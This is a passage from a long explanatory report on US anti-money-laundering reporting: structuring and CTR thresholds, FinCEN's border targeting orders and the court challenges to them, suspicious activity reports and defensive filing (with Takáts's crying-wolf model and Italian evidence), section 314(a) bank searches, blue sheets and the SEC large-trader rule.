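An agency can reverse its own policy, so Congress put the limit into law in 2019. Under the *Taxpayer First Act*, the IRS can seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. The IRS must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner then asks for a hearing, the IRS must return the money unless a court finds, normally within another 30 days, probable cause for both the structuring and the underlying illegality. The Institute for Justice's *Trump Signs Bill to Protect Small-Business Owners from IRS Seizures* (2019) notes that the reform is named after two of the law firm's clients, Jeff Hirsch and Randy Sowers, whose money the IRS had seized. The limit applies only to the IRS, however, and structuring lawfully earned cash is still a crime.

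### Lower thresholds along the border

The Treasury can also respond to structuring by lowering the threshold in places where it expects the practice. Congress gave it this power in 1988 out of concern that launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. Under a geographic targeting order, firms in a chosen area must report smaller amounts for up to 180 days, and the Treasury can renew the order.

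A lower threshold makes splitting more laborious. The dealer needs four transactions to split the $36,000 at $9,000 a time. The dealer would need 40 at $900 a time to stay below a $1,000 threshold, and 180 if firms had to report everything above $200. But a low threshold also covers many more honest customers.

In March 2025 FinCEN ordered all money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, the lowest of these figures. That September it raised the minimum to $1,000 in an order that also covered parts of Arizona (RegAlert, 2025). In March 2026 it added parts of New Mexico. The current order is FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026).

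| In force | Cash transactions to report | States with covered areas |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April to 9 September 2025 | Above $200 and below $10,000 | California, Texas |
| 10 September 2025 to 6 March 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Arizona, California, Texas |
| 7 March to 2 September 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Arizona, California, New Mexico, Texas |
| 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 | $1,000 to $10,000 | New Mexico, Texas |

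The first order immediately affected Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego firm that cashes pay cheques and sends money transfers. The firm had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a CTR. Its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that the order applied to at least 99% of its transactions and would add at least 14 hours of paperwork a day. The firm usually has one person on duty. Its lawyers argued that even with software that cut each report to four minutes, the paperwork would take almost five hours a day.

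During the one week in which the order applied to Novedades, the firm also lost 50% to 60% of the customers to whom Escobar explained the new rule in the shop. Some feared that the government would put them on a list of criminals. Others planned to use a shop in a ZIP code outside the order, and a similar business was five minutes' drive away. These are the plaintiffs' figures, but another San Diego firm reported the same loss and firms in Texas reported similar ones.

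Criminals can also avoid the 2025 order by driving a short distance to a business outside the ZIP codes it covers. In 1989 the Treasury said it would keep such orders confidential because otherwise "criminals merely will move on to another non-targeted branch". FinCEN nevertheless published the 2025 order, including the ZIP codes.

Novedades sued, and a federal judge blocked the order in the San Diego area. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld that decision by two votes to one in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026). The majority held that the order was probably unlawful because FinCEN had not invited public comment or considered what compliance would cost. It reasoned that public comment was required because the order applied to every money services business in an area of more than a million people, which made it a general rule. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented, arguing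 that the lower court had relied on broad claims of financial harm without examining them closely enough. Neither of the majority's reasons would necessarily prevent FinCEN from setting a low threshold after taking public comment and studying the costs.

FinCEN dropped California and Arizona when it next renewed the order, according to *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) from the Institute for Justice, which represents Novedades. In Texas, two federal judges had blocked the original order for some firms. The second adopted the first's reasoning, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. On 7 December 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, also upheld a block. Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin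 air'* (2026) reported that the court criticized a single dollar figure most harshly.

The government has therefore lost in both appeals courts, but the current order, by its terms, still applies to money services businesses in the listed parts of Texas and New Mexico until 1 March 2027. It exempts firms that already have court protection from the original order, for as long as that protection lasts.

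### When avoiding a CTR leads to a SAR

A customer who avoids a CTR can cause a bank to file a SAR instead, because a suspected attempt to evade a CTR is a ground for filing a SAR. By splitting the $36,000, the dealer avoids a certain CTR but risks a SAR, which is more dangerous because the bank is telling investigators that it thinks something is wrong.

The suspicion trigger also fills some gaps in the aggregation rule. FinCEN (2025) defines structuring to include transactions "in any amount", on one or more days and at one or more institutions. A bank can therefore report $9,000 deposits made on successive days, even though no single day's total requires a CTR. Deposits spread across several banks are harder to detect, since each bank sees only the deposits made there.

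A restaurant that deposits $9,400 in cash each day produces the same pattern as a launderer who splits cash to stay below the threshold. Banks often filed SARs on restaurants and other small businesses whose cash transactions had ordinary explanations, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Banks tend to close the accounts of customers with many SARs, so some of these businesses may have lost access to banking.

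In October 2025 FinCEN and four other financial regulators told banks that transactions at or near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a SAR. The bank also needs some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid a report. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, said that SARs should help police without "overwhelming the system with noise" (FinCEN, 2025).

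The guidance restated the existing rule, so a bank still has to decide what counts as a reason. The best evidence often comes from tellers. In 93 of the 235 files that TIGTA examined, investigators used interviews with bank employees. A teller might remember a customer who took back some of the cash after learning that the bank would have to file a form. Ratzlaf had done something similar, cancelling purchases at banks that said they would report them. Monitoring software that checks only dates and amounts would miss such behaviour unless the teller recorded it.

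### How much cash sits just below $10,000

If structuring is common, there should be unusually many deposits just below $10,000 and unusually few just above it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, a researcher would count deposits in narrow bands, use the bands further from the threshold to estimate how many deposits would fall between $9,000 and $10,000 without structuring, and compare that estimate with the actual number.

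There is little public evidence of this kind for cash deposits. Banks do not normally report deposits below the threshold, so CTR data mostly lack amounts just under it. TIGTA found transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 209 of its 235 files (89%), but investigators had selected those accounts because their transactions looked like structuring. The files therefore cannot show how common such amounts are among bank customers in general. In 68 of the files, the same people had also made transactions above $10,000, which suggests that they did not always care whether the bank filed a report.

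Even a proper count would measure evasion imperfectly. Some businesses keep deposits below $10,000 because of their insurance, and some owners in TIGTA's sample said friends or bank staff had advised them to. These deposits would add to the bunching, but a launderer who splits $36,000 into nine deposits of $4,000 would not.

The border orders could provide better data, because covered firms report transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 and FinCEN could look for bunching near the top of that range. Customers of a shop like Novedades typically cash a pay cheque and then buy groceries across the street, so a cluster of $9,500 transactions there would be hard to explain as ordinary business.

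## Suspicious activity reports and defensive filing

A launderer who never handles cash never triggers a CTR. The SAR, which US banks have filed since 1996, also covers wire transfers, cheques and loans. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that regulators left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers could not learn a simple rule and work around it. The same vagueness leaves banks unsure what they must report. A bank can be fined for failing to file a report but not for filing an unnecessary one, so it has a reason to protect itself by reporting weakly suspicious activity, a practice called defensive filing.

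### From an alert to a report

Suppose 12 strangers each send $700 to an account that normally receives only a salary, and the owner forwards the money abroad within hours. The owner may be a money mule, someone who passes on stolen money, knowingly or not. A bank would typically handle the case as follows.

1. Monitoring software compares the transfers with known patterns and with the account's history, and creates an alert.
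2. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation. The owner might be collecting money for a group holiday, for example. If the explanation holds up, the analyst closes the alert.
3. If it does not, a compliance officer decides whether the activity meets the legal test for a SAR.
4. The bank completes the form and writes a narrative, a short account of what happened and why it looks wrong.
5. The bank sends the report to FinCEN and keeps a copy, with the supporting documents, for five years.

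*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the legal test for banks. The 12 transfers total $8,400, above the $5,000 minimum. Attempted transactions count too, so a bank that blocks a transfer may still have to report it. A bank may also voluntarily report sums below the minimum. For money services businesses, the minimum is $2,000.

A bank "knows" of wrongdoing if a customer admits to a teller that the money is stolen, and it "suspects" wrongdoing if an analyst concludes that the customer is probably a money mule. The phrase "has reason to suspect" covers warning signs that the bank overlooked. Banks worry most about this phrase because inspectors apply it afterwards, when the customer may already be under arrest and the signs look obvious.

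The narrative can be short because a bank must give the supporting documents to FinCEN, law enforcement or its regulators on request. Investigators can therefore also use a SAR to learn which bank holds useful records.

### Secrecy and legal immunity

The bank must not tell the account's owner about the SAR. If the owner sues and subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to hand it over and must inform FinCEN of the request. Government officials must keep SARs secret too, except where their duties require disclosure.

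In FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), five federal agencies restated why suspicious activity reports are kept confidential. Disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. The agencies issued the statement because banks had asked how much they could tell customers caught up in payment fraud, especially cheque fraud.

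The secrecy rule covers the report but not the facts behind it. A bank may ask the owner who the 12 senders are, warn the owner about money mule schemes, or explain that it is closing the account because of suspected fraud, even if a well-informed customer could guess that a SAR exists. These conversations can prevent unnecessary reports, since the customer is often the only person who can explain an odd payment. A bank that wrongly believes it must stay silent won't get that explanation, so it has more reason to file.

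Federal law also protects the bank and its employees from liability to anyone for filing a SAR or for not telling the customer about it. Without this immunity, a bank might not report a rich customer for fear of a lawsuit. But immunity and secrecy together remove most of the pressure to avoid careless reports. The bank loses little more than staff time by filing an unnecessary SAR, and a customer who is wrongly reported normally never finds out, so cannot correct the mistake.

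### A deadline that starts at detection

A bank must file a SAR within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it had no suspect at that point, it may take up to 30 more days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. For urgent matters, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

These deadlines put no limit on how long detection takes. In the following example, the bank files on time.

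| Date | Event | Days since the first transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Strangers start sending money to the account | 0 |
| 1 July | An analyst detects facts that may justify a SAR | 181 |
| 31 July | The bank files on the last permitted day | 211 |

The 30-day deadline for a suspicious activity report runs from detection, so a report filed 30 days after the analyst noticed the transfers would have been on time even if noticing them had taken three years. This bank would have reported 30 days sooner by filing on the day of detection, and about 90 days sooner by detecting the scheme in half the time. The 15-day deadline for a currency transaction report (CTR) runs from the transaction itself.

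It can also be unclear when the 30 days begin. An alert may show only that an account is behaving unusually, so a bank can argue that it detected the relevant facts later, when an analyst examined the account. An alert could then wait in a queue for weeks before the 30 days begin. This problem is limited somewhat because banks must run monitoring programmes suited to their risks, and regulators can punish a bank whose programme is too slow or weak. But these duties require reasonable effort and do not set a number of days.

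Repeat reports can be slower still. Under FinCEN's optional schedule for activity that continues after a first SAR, the bank detects the activity on day 0, files on day 30, watches the account for another 90 days and files again by day 150. FinCEN might therefore not learn of a transfer made on day 31 until day 150, 119 days later.

Delay matters most when the authorities could still recover the money. FinCEN runs a separate Rapid Response Program for victims of online fraud, working with police and foreign counterparts to freeze stolen funds. In fiscal year 2025 its partners froze $182.2 million, half of the losses reported to the programme. An ordinary SAR filed months after the theft is more useful for tracing the thief than for recovering the money.

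### How many cases SARs and CTRs start

In fiscal year 2025, firms filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), up from 4.3 million SARs in 2022. The best public figures on what these reports led to come from IRS Criminal Investigation. Of the investigations it opened that year, 11.7% began with a Bank Secrecy Act report. Among those, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, so about 104 of every 1,000 new investigations began with a SAR and 11 with a CTR.

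Dividing each share by the number of reports filed gives a rough yield per report:

(89.3 / 4.8) / (9.2 / 21.5) ≈ 43

A SAR was therefore about 43 times as likely as a CTR to start an IRS-CI investigation. Some difference is unsurprising, since someone at a bank has already judged the activity in a SAR suspicious, while a CTR may only record a busy restaurant's cash deposits. But the size of the difference depends heavily on how one measures it.

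| Measure, fiscal year 2025 | SARs | CTRs | SAR advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS-CI investigations started, per report filed | – | – | About 43 times |
| IRS-CI investigations started, per search | – | – | About 4 times |
| Reports on subjects of five FBI programmes | 20,132 | 18,318 | 1.1 times |
| The same, per 100,000 reports filed | 419 | 85 | About 5 times |

The figure per search is much lower because IRS-CI searches SARs more often than CTRs. According to the IRS, its investigators searched SARs about 2.2 million times that year and CTRs about 1.0 million times, although firms had filed more than four times as many CTRs as SARs. Part of the 43-to-1 ratio may therefore reflect where investigators look for new cases. Searches are an imperfect measure of effort, since many are for people already under investigation.

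The ratio also doesn't account for the time each report takes. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a SAR. FinCEN's more recent estimate for a CTR is eight minutes, so a SAR takes roughly 4 to 22 times as long. Per hour spent on forms, SARs would then have started between 2 and 12 times as many investigations as CTRs. Even this range overstates SARs' yield per hour, because it leaves out the time analysts spend on alerts that never become reports.

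The figure of 43 is rough for several other reasons. It describes one agency, which specialises in financial crime. An investigation opened in 2025 may have begun with a report from an earlier year. One customer can be the subject of several SARs, so the yield per suspicious customer is higher than the yield per SAR. An investigation may also end without a charge.

Most importantly, the ratio reflects only how cases begin. About 88% of IRS-CI's investigations began with something other than a BSA report, and investigators then used SARs and CTRs to find accounts and associates. A CTR concerned the main subject of 66.8% of new investigations. The IRS and FinCEN describe the figure for SARs differently, so it was either 79.7% or about 71%. By either figure, SARs were only slightly more common than CTRs among people under investigation.

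The two reports also depend on each other. Some SARs describe customers who split cash transactions to avoid a CTR, an offence that would not exist without the CTR threshold. When such a SAR starts an investigation, the investigation is credited entirely to SARs, although the cash threshold made it possible.

### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the boy raises so many false alarms that the villagers ignore him when a wolf comes. Takáts applied this idea to banks in what he describes as the first formal analysis of money laundering enforcement. His model covers one bank and one transfer.

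1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a signal that the transfer is either more or less likely to be laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it money.
3. The government sees only whether a report has arrived, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

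In a simplified model of the bank's decision, let p be the probability that a transfer is laundering, c the cost of a report, q the chance that the authorities discover and punish a missed case, and F the fine. Staying silent costs the bank pqF on average, and reporting costs c, so the bank saves money on average by reporting whenever p exceeds c/(qF). A larger fine lowers this threshold.

With illustrative values of c = $200, q = 10% and F = $100,000, the bank reports any transfer with more than a 2% chance of being laundering. If the fine rises to $1 million, the cutoff falls to 0.2%. How this affects the quality of reports depends on how many transfers lie between the two cutoffs. Suppose the bank has 100 transfers with a 20% chance of being laundering, 1,000 with a 1% chance and 10,000 with a 0.1% chance.

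| Fine | Cutoff | Reports | Laundering cases reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| $1 million | 0.2% | 1,100 | 30 | 2.7% |
| $10 million | 0.02% | 11,100 | 40 | 0.4% |

The higher fines make the bank report more launderers, but they also make each report less likely to identify one. If the police have time to investigate only 100 reports and cannot tell good ones from bad, they will find about 20 launderers at the lowest fine, three at the middle one and usually none at the highest.

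Takáts's own model differs from this version in that the bank's signal is either high or low, not a probability on a continuous scale, and the government chooses q by deciding how much to investigate. Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A high signal then means an 8.3% chance of laundering, and a low signal about 0.1%. If the bank reports only high signals, a report raises the government's estimate from 1% to 8.3%, but if it reports everything, a report leaves the estimate at 1%.

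The model therefore has three possible outcomes when a suitable fine exists. If fines are very low, the bank does not monitor. If they are moderate, it monitors and reports only the high signals, which increases prosecutions. If they are very high, it reports everything, and prosecutions fall back to the level they would be at if it reported nothing, but the bank still pays for monitoring and paperwork.

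#### Lower fines, safe harbours and reporting fees

The most direct remedy Takáts proposes is to lower the fines. He argues that the usual case for harsh penalties does not apply because banks are informants, not the criminals the law is trying to deter. He also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which regulators promise not to fine banks that report well.

His most unusual remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. In the simplified version, a $1,800 fee would raise the cost of a report from $200 to $2,000 and, with a $1 million fine, return the cutoff to 2%. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks would still have a reason to be selective but wouldn't pay more on average.

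A reporting fee can work in cases where no fine would. A fine must be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile but low enough that the bank does not report everything, and if reports are too cheap, no fine meets both conditions. With the 1% base rate and the 90% accurate signal, a suitable fine exists only if monitoring a transfer costs at most about eight times as much as reporting it. Technology that makes reports cheaper can therefore make them worse. Cutting the cost of a SAR from $200 to $20 would lower the bank's cutoff for reporting as much as a tenfold increase in the fine.

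The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. A government that takes the crime more seriously will investigate more, which raises q and puts more pressure on the bank even if the fine stays the same. Takáts concludes that the higher fines after the September 2001 terrorist attacks were an understandable mistake.

#### Does the American evidence fit?

The trends Takáts collected fit his argument. FinCEN's fines for failures to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions, however, peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

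These trends cannot show that extra reports caused the fall in prosecutions. After 2001, prosecutors may have shifted their attention from laundering to terrorism, or charged launderers with other crimes. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed about the same. FinCEN's warning is more direct evidence of defensive filing, although it does not describe how much the practice harmed investigations.

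The model's most questionable assumption is that a report carries no information except its existence. A real SAR has names, amounts and a narrative, so an experienced reader can often tell a strong one from a weak one. At five minutes each, a little over 200 full-time staff could read all 4.8 million SARs in a year, which would take 400,000 hours. Investigating even a small share of them properly would take far more people.

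Weak reports also do less harm when investigators search by name, because a SAR that seemed unconvincing when the bank filed it may still help a detective looking up a suspect. The harm is greater when an agency reads through new SARs to find cases it does not yet know about, because it has to sort the strong reports from the weak. SARs are much better than CTRs at starting new cases, so defensive filing threatens the main advantage of SARs.

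### Two studies of Italian banks

The evidence from Italy is better because its financial intelligence unit, the counterpart of FinCEN, rates the reports it receives. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used these ratings to study what happened after inspectors visited a bank. The data cover 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

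The researchers used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in reports at inspected banks with the change at similar banks that were not inspected, because banks might have reported more even without an inspection. If an inspected bank goes from 10 reports a quarter to 14, while similar uninspected banks go from 10 to 12, the researchers attribute two of the four extra reports to the inspection. They matched banks on size, region, transactions and past reporting.

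After adjustment, an inspection raised a bank's reports by about 18%. The unadjusted average at inspected banks had nearly doubled, from 22 reports a quarter to 40. The effect came mainly from inspections that led to disciplinary action, and it was stronger at larger banks. Pressure on banks therefore produces more reports, as Takáts predicted.

The researchers also found that the increase included reports that the intelligence unit rated as high-risk, and concluded that inspections increased the quantity of information without reducing its quality. But a larger number of high-risk reports does not rule out crying wolf, because dilution depends on their share of all reports. In the illustrative table above, a higher fine raises the number of correct reports from 20 to 30 while their share falls sharply.

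The study's unadjusted averages suggest a mild dilution. High-rated reports at inspected banks rose from 12 to 19 a quarter, and low-rated ones from about 10 to 21, so the high-rated share fell from 55% to 47%. These averages are weak evidence because they do not separate the effect of inspections from other changes, and a few very large banks dominate them. But even if inspections caused the whole decline, their effect would be far smaller than the collapse Takáts warned about.

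Italian banks may have started from a low level of reporting, since half of the quarterly observations in the study showed two reports or fewer. Takáts's model also predicts that more pressure will help at banks that report too little. The study therefore cannot show what would happen at a large American bank that already files defensively. Inspectors did not choose banks at random, so some difference that the matching missed could explain part of the result. All four researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out inspections.

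dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about an earlier period. In 2009 Italy replaced standard criteria for suspicion with a risk-based approach, under which banks had to use their own judgment. Lawmakers hoped for fewer and better reports. The researchers studied Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that banks had probably begun to report on less evidence, so that false positives rose.

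Their theory adds another reason to worry about false positives, which is that they weaken deterrence. In the theory, potential launderers compare the risk of being reported if they launder money with the risk if they stay honest. If banks report 80% of laundering transactions and 1% of innocent ones, laundering adds 79 percentage points to the risk. If banks report everyone, laundering adds nothing to the risk, so reports no longer deter it. The theory exaggerates this problem because it assumes that a reported customer faces the same expected penalty whether guilty or innocent, when police and courts clear many of the innocent people whom banks report.

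The evidence for their conclusion is indirect. Nobody can observe how much proof a bank demands before it reports, so the researchers estimated it from the number of reports relative to recorded crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking. They took more reports per crime to mean a lower standard of proof, but a province could also have more because its banks had become better at spotting laundering. The researchers could not measure missed cases, and inferred from their theory that these had fallen.

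Both studies can be right. A national reform may have lowered the standard of proof after 2009, while inspections in 2012 and 2013 pushed individual banks that had reported too little to file more reports of both kinds. Gara and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they had quality ratings and a comparison group. Neither study measured how often reports led to convictions.

How regulators apply pressure may also affect reporting. Gara and colleagues cite Unger and van Waarden's comparison of the Netherlands and the United States, which both moved to a risk-based approach. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where regulators relied on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States, where they relied on harsh penalties. The comparison covers only two countries, so other differences between them could explain the result.

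### Attempts to reduce low-value reports

A higher dollar minimum would not stop defensive filing, because a bank's fear of missing suspicious activity does not depend much on the amount. US regulators have instead tried to end habits that generate paperwork. The October 2025 guidance on cash deposits near $10,000 also covered repeat reports and decisions not to file.

Repeat reports grew out of FinCEN's advice to banks in October 2000 to report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, as a rule of thumb. Over time this came to be seen as a duty to review every customer separately after a SAR. Under FinCEN's optional schedule, a bank files four SARs in the first year on a customer whose suspicious activity never stops, with reports due by days 30, 150, 240 and 330. FinCEN has now told banks that they need no separate review and can rely on their normal monitoring, as long as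 it is reasonably designed to catch such activity.

The guidance also told banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually be enough if they choose to. Writing a careful defence of each closed alert makes not filing more expensive. If the defence costs n, the cutoff in the simplified model becomes (c − n)/(qF). With a $200 report, a $150 defence and a $1 million fine, the cutoff falls from 0.2% to 0.05%. Once the defence costs as much as the report, the bank saves money by reporting every alert.

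Banks may keep writing these defences, because the guidance did not change the law and a bank accused years later of ignoring an obvious launderer will want a record of its reasoning. But the agencies that inspect banks signed the guidance, which makes it harder for their inspectors to demand more. The 4.8 million SARs filed in fiscal year 2025 cannot show whether the guidance worked, because it came out just after that year ended.

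In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger reform that would change what regulators punish. It would set new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, meaning the policies, training, audits and compliance staff that financial firms must maintain. The proposal covers 11 kinds of firm, including banks, casinos and dealers in precious metals, and would give FinCEN a larger role in supervising them. Three federal bank regulators joined FinCEN that month, and the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July.

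Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarises the main changes for banks, which would have to take the government's priorities into account and concentrate on their riskiest customers and activities. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators would then focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

In the model, this would lower q, the chance of punishment for a single missed report. If q fell from 10% to 2% while the fine stayed at $1 million, the cutoff would rise from 0.2% to 1%, and banks could safely leave many weak cases unreported. But a bank under less pressure would also have less reason to pay for monitoring and might then report too little, as some US drug distributors did with suspicious opioid orders. The proposal's success would depend on whether regulators can recognise when a bank has stopped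 looking for suspicious activity.

Banks also cannot know in advance which mistakes regulators will call isolated. A bank may see a hundred missed reports as separate small errors, while an inspector may see a systemic failure. Penalties for serious failures remain large. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, in cases against TD Bank, the cash transport company Brink's and a card club. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a securities broker. These penalties may influence a cautious compliance officer more than a promise of leniency for small mistakes.

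The proposed programme rules are not yet in force. The public comment period on the April proposal closed on 9 June 2026, and Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals in late October. On 17 November FinCEN issued another proposal, on the checks that firms make on their customers. The FDIC (2026), a bank regulator, welcomed it as giving banks more flexibility. The accounting firm BDO expects firms to have roughly 12 months to comply once the programme rule is final, so even a final rule in January 2027 would probably not bind banks until early 2028.

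## Records produced on request: bank searches and stock-trading data

Banks know far more about their customers than they report in CTRs and SARs, and investigators can get the rest only by asking. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an agency can send one request to nearly 14,000 financial institutions at once. For decades, American stock market regulators also relied on requests. After a sudden crash in 2010, they decided to collect a record of every order automatically, and the industry still disputes the cost and the implications for investors' privacy.

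### How a bank search works

Suppose a detective is investigating the owner of a trucking company for money laundering and cannot find out where the owner banks. The steps below come from a FinCEN fact sheet (2025) and FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions*.

1. The detective's agency certifies to FinCEN that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing. In a laundering case it must also certify that the matter is significant and that ordinary methods have failed to locate the information.
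2. If FinCEN approves the request, it posts the owner's name, address and other identifying details on a secure website. It notifies institutions of new requests every two weeks.
3. Each institution searches for accounts that the owner holds or held in the past 12 months, and for transactions outside any account in the past six months.
4. An institution that finds a match has two weeks to tick a box beside the name. FinCEN tells the others not to reply.

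A bank that keeps some account records on paper has to search those too, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

The tick means only that the bank has, or recently had, dealings with someone who matches the description. To see statements or transfers, the detective needs a subpoena or another legal order, and must meet whatever standard of evidence applies to it.

An approved request may wait up to two weeks for the next posting, so the detective could wait about four weeks for the last matches. That is close to a bank's 30-day deadline for filing a SAR, and the subpoena then adds more time. The IRS says its programme to standardise its subpoenas to banks and the banks' replies speeds up investigations.

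### Nine matches per subject

In fiscal year 2025, 114 law enforcement agencies made 1,065 requests, 58 about terrorism and the rest about money laundering. FinCEN counted 6,883 subjects, 13,887 participating institutions and 64,259 positive responses, or about nine responses per subject. Individual subjects could differ widely from this average, because a company with accounts at 40 banks would offset several people with none. FinCEN does not publish how many subjects produced at least one match.

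Agencies now use the programme much more than they once did. Totals in ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) imply that FinCEN processed 8,219 requests between late 2002 and the end of September 2025. About 13% of them came in the last of those 23 years.

Some matches are mistakes because two customers can share a name. When FinCEN asked for comments on the programme in 2025, six of the eight organisations that discussed it wanted requests to include more identifying details. They said that ruling out false matches took staff away from riskier customers.

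FinCEN assumes that banks spend an average of four minutes on each name, because most search automatically and most searches find either nothing or a clear match. It raised this estimate to 32 minutes in 2022 after banks objected, then returned to four in 2025. One credit union said its staff could need one to two days for a request. FinCEN estimates the total cost to firms at about $67 million a year, but it based this on an average of 116 requests a year, far fewer than the 1,065 it reports for fiscal year 2025. The true cost may be several times higher.

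There is little evidence on how often a match leads to a conviction. Of 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, 14 had used section 314(a). Agencies nominate cases that show how useful Bank Secrecy Act data can be, so the share among ordinary cases is probably lower.

### What a search misses and what it protects

A bank search covers only the names that investigators submit. If the trucking company's owner keeps the money in a cousin's account, a search for the owner won't find it, and the detective can add the cousin only after learning that the cousin is involved. A search also can't reveal a launderer whom nobody suspects, though a SAR sometimes does. The EU's power to request information from AI developers has a similar weakness, because officials must first know what to ask about.

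The search also covers a shorter period than banks' records do. If the owner closed an account in June 2024 and the request reached the bank in September 2025, the bank would not have to report the account, because it closed more than 12 months earlier. The bank may still have the statements, since firms must generally keep certain Bank Secrecy Act records for five years, as BankersOnline notes. A detective who already knew which bank held the account could subpoena the statements. Neither a search nor a subpoena will help if the bank never recorded the customer's identity or has since destroyed the file.

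When banks search their records on request, most customers' data never leaves the bank. If all 13,887 institutions searched for all 6,883 subjects, they ran about 96 million searches, and about one in 1,500 produced a reply. By contrast, firms send every CTR to the government, including the great majority that police never open.

Under Section 314(a), FinCEN shows the names of suspects to some 20,000 contacts at financial institutions. Some of those suspects will be innocent, and a bank that learns of the suspicion may treat them differently. No judge has to approve the search, and one commenter on the programme wanted FinCEN to require a warrant. A warrant would protect suspects better, but it would slow down a search that discloses little more than where someone banks.

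### Blue sheets

Stock market regulators can ask broader questions than a detective can under section 314(a). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees US stock trading together with the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises brokers. For decades, regulators sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper. In the late 1980s they replaced the paper with an electronic system, still nicknamed "blue sheets", and in 2001 the SEC wrote it into its rules. This history comes from the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a request for public comment on how the agency should collect trading data.

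If a company's share price jumps when a rival announces a takeover, and regulators suspect that someone bought shares on inside information, they can ask brokers which customers traded the shares in the preceding weeks. For each trade, the broker returns the date, price, amount and account number, along with the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. If a buyer works for the rival, the employer field may reveal it. Regulators can therefore sometimes start with only a share and a date instead of a suspect's name, provided there is a visible event to ask about and firms can search their records by that event.

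Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they are a poor tool against spoofing, in which a trader places large orders without meaning to complete them. For example, a spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might offer 50,000 shares for sale, wait for the price to drop, buy 1,000 shares and cancel the offer. The blue sheet would show only an ordinary purchase of 1,000 shares.

### The large-trader rule

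The SEC's large-trader rule combines all three triggers. Anyone whose trades in listed shares and options reach either of two levels must register with the SEC:

- two million shares or $20 million in a day
- 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month

The SEC gives each large trader an identification number, which the trader must pass on to its brokers. Crossing the threshold therefore makes the trader known to the SEC, but the brokers keep the records of its trading and hand them over only on request. The SEC can also request data on unregistered customers who a broker knows, or has reason to know, are large traders. This wording resembles the test for a SAR, except that the broker has to recognise the size of the customer's trading rather than a crime.

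The rule also prevents two kinds of splitting that escape a CTR. An investor who buys $5 million of shares through each of five brokers on one day must register because the purchases total $25 million, even though no single broker sees the full amount. An investor who trades $12 million on each of 20 days stays below the daily threshold but passes the monthly one with $240 million. The totals include accounts that the trader controls through other people.

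This aggregation rule can cover trades made through different firms because the trader, who knows the total, must add them up. A similar rule for cash would require launderers to report themselves. Large traders have less reason to hide, because trading in large amounts is legal and registration does not imply wrongdoing.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within minutes. The "flash crash" temporarily erased about $1 trillion in market value and prompted a new reporting system, according to Global Relay's *CAT might not have nine lives*.

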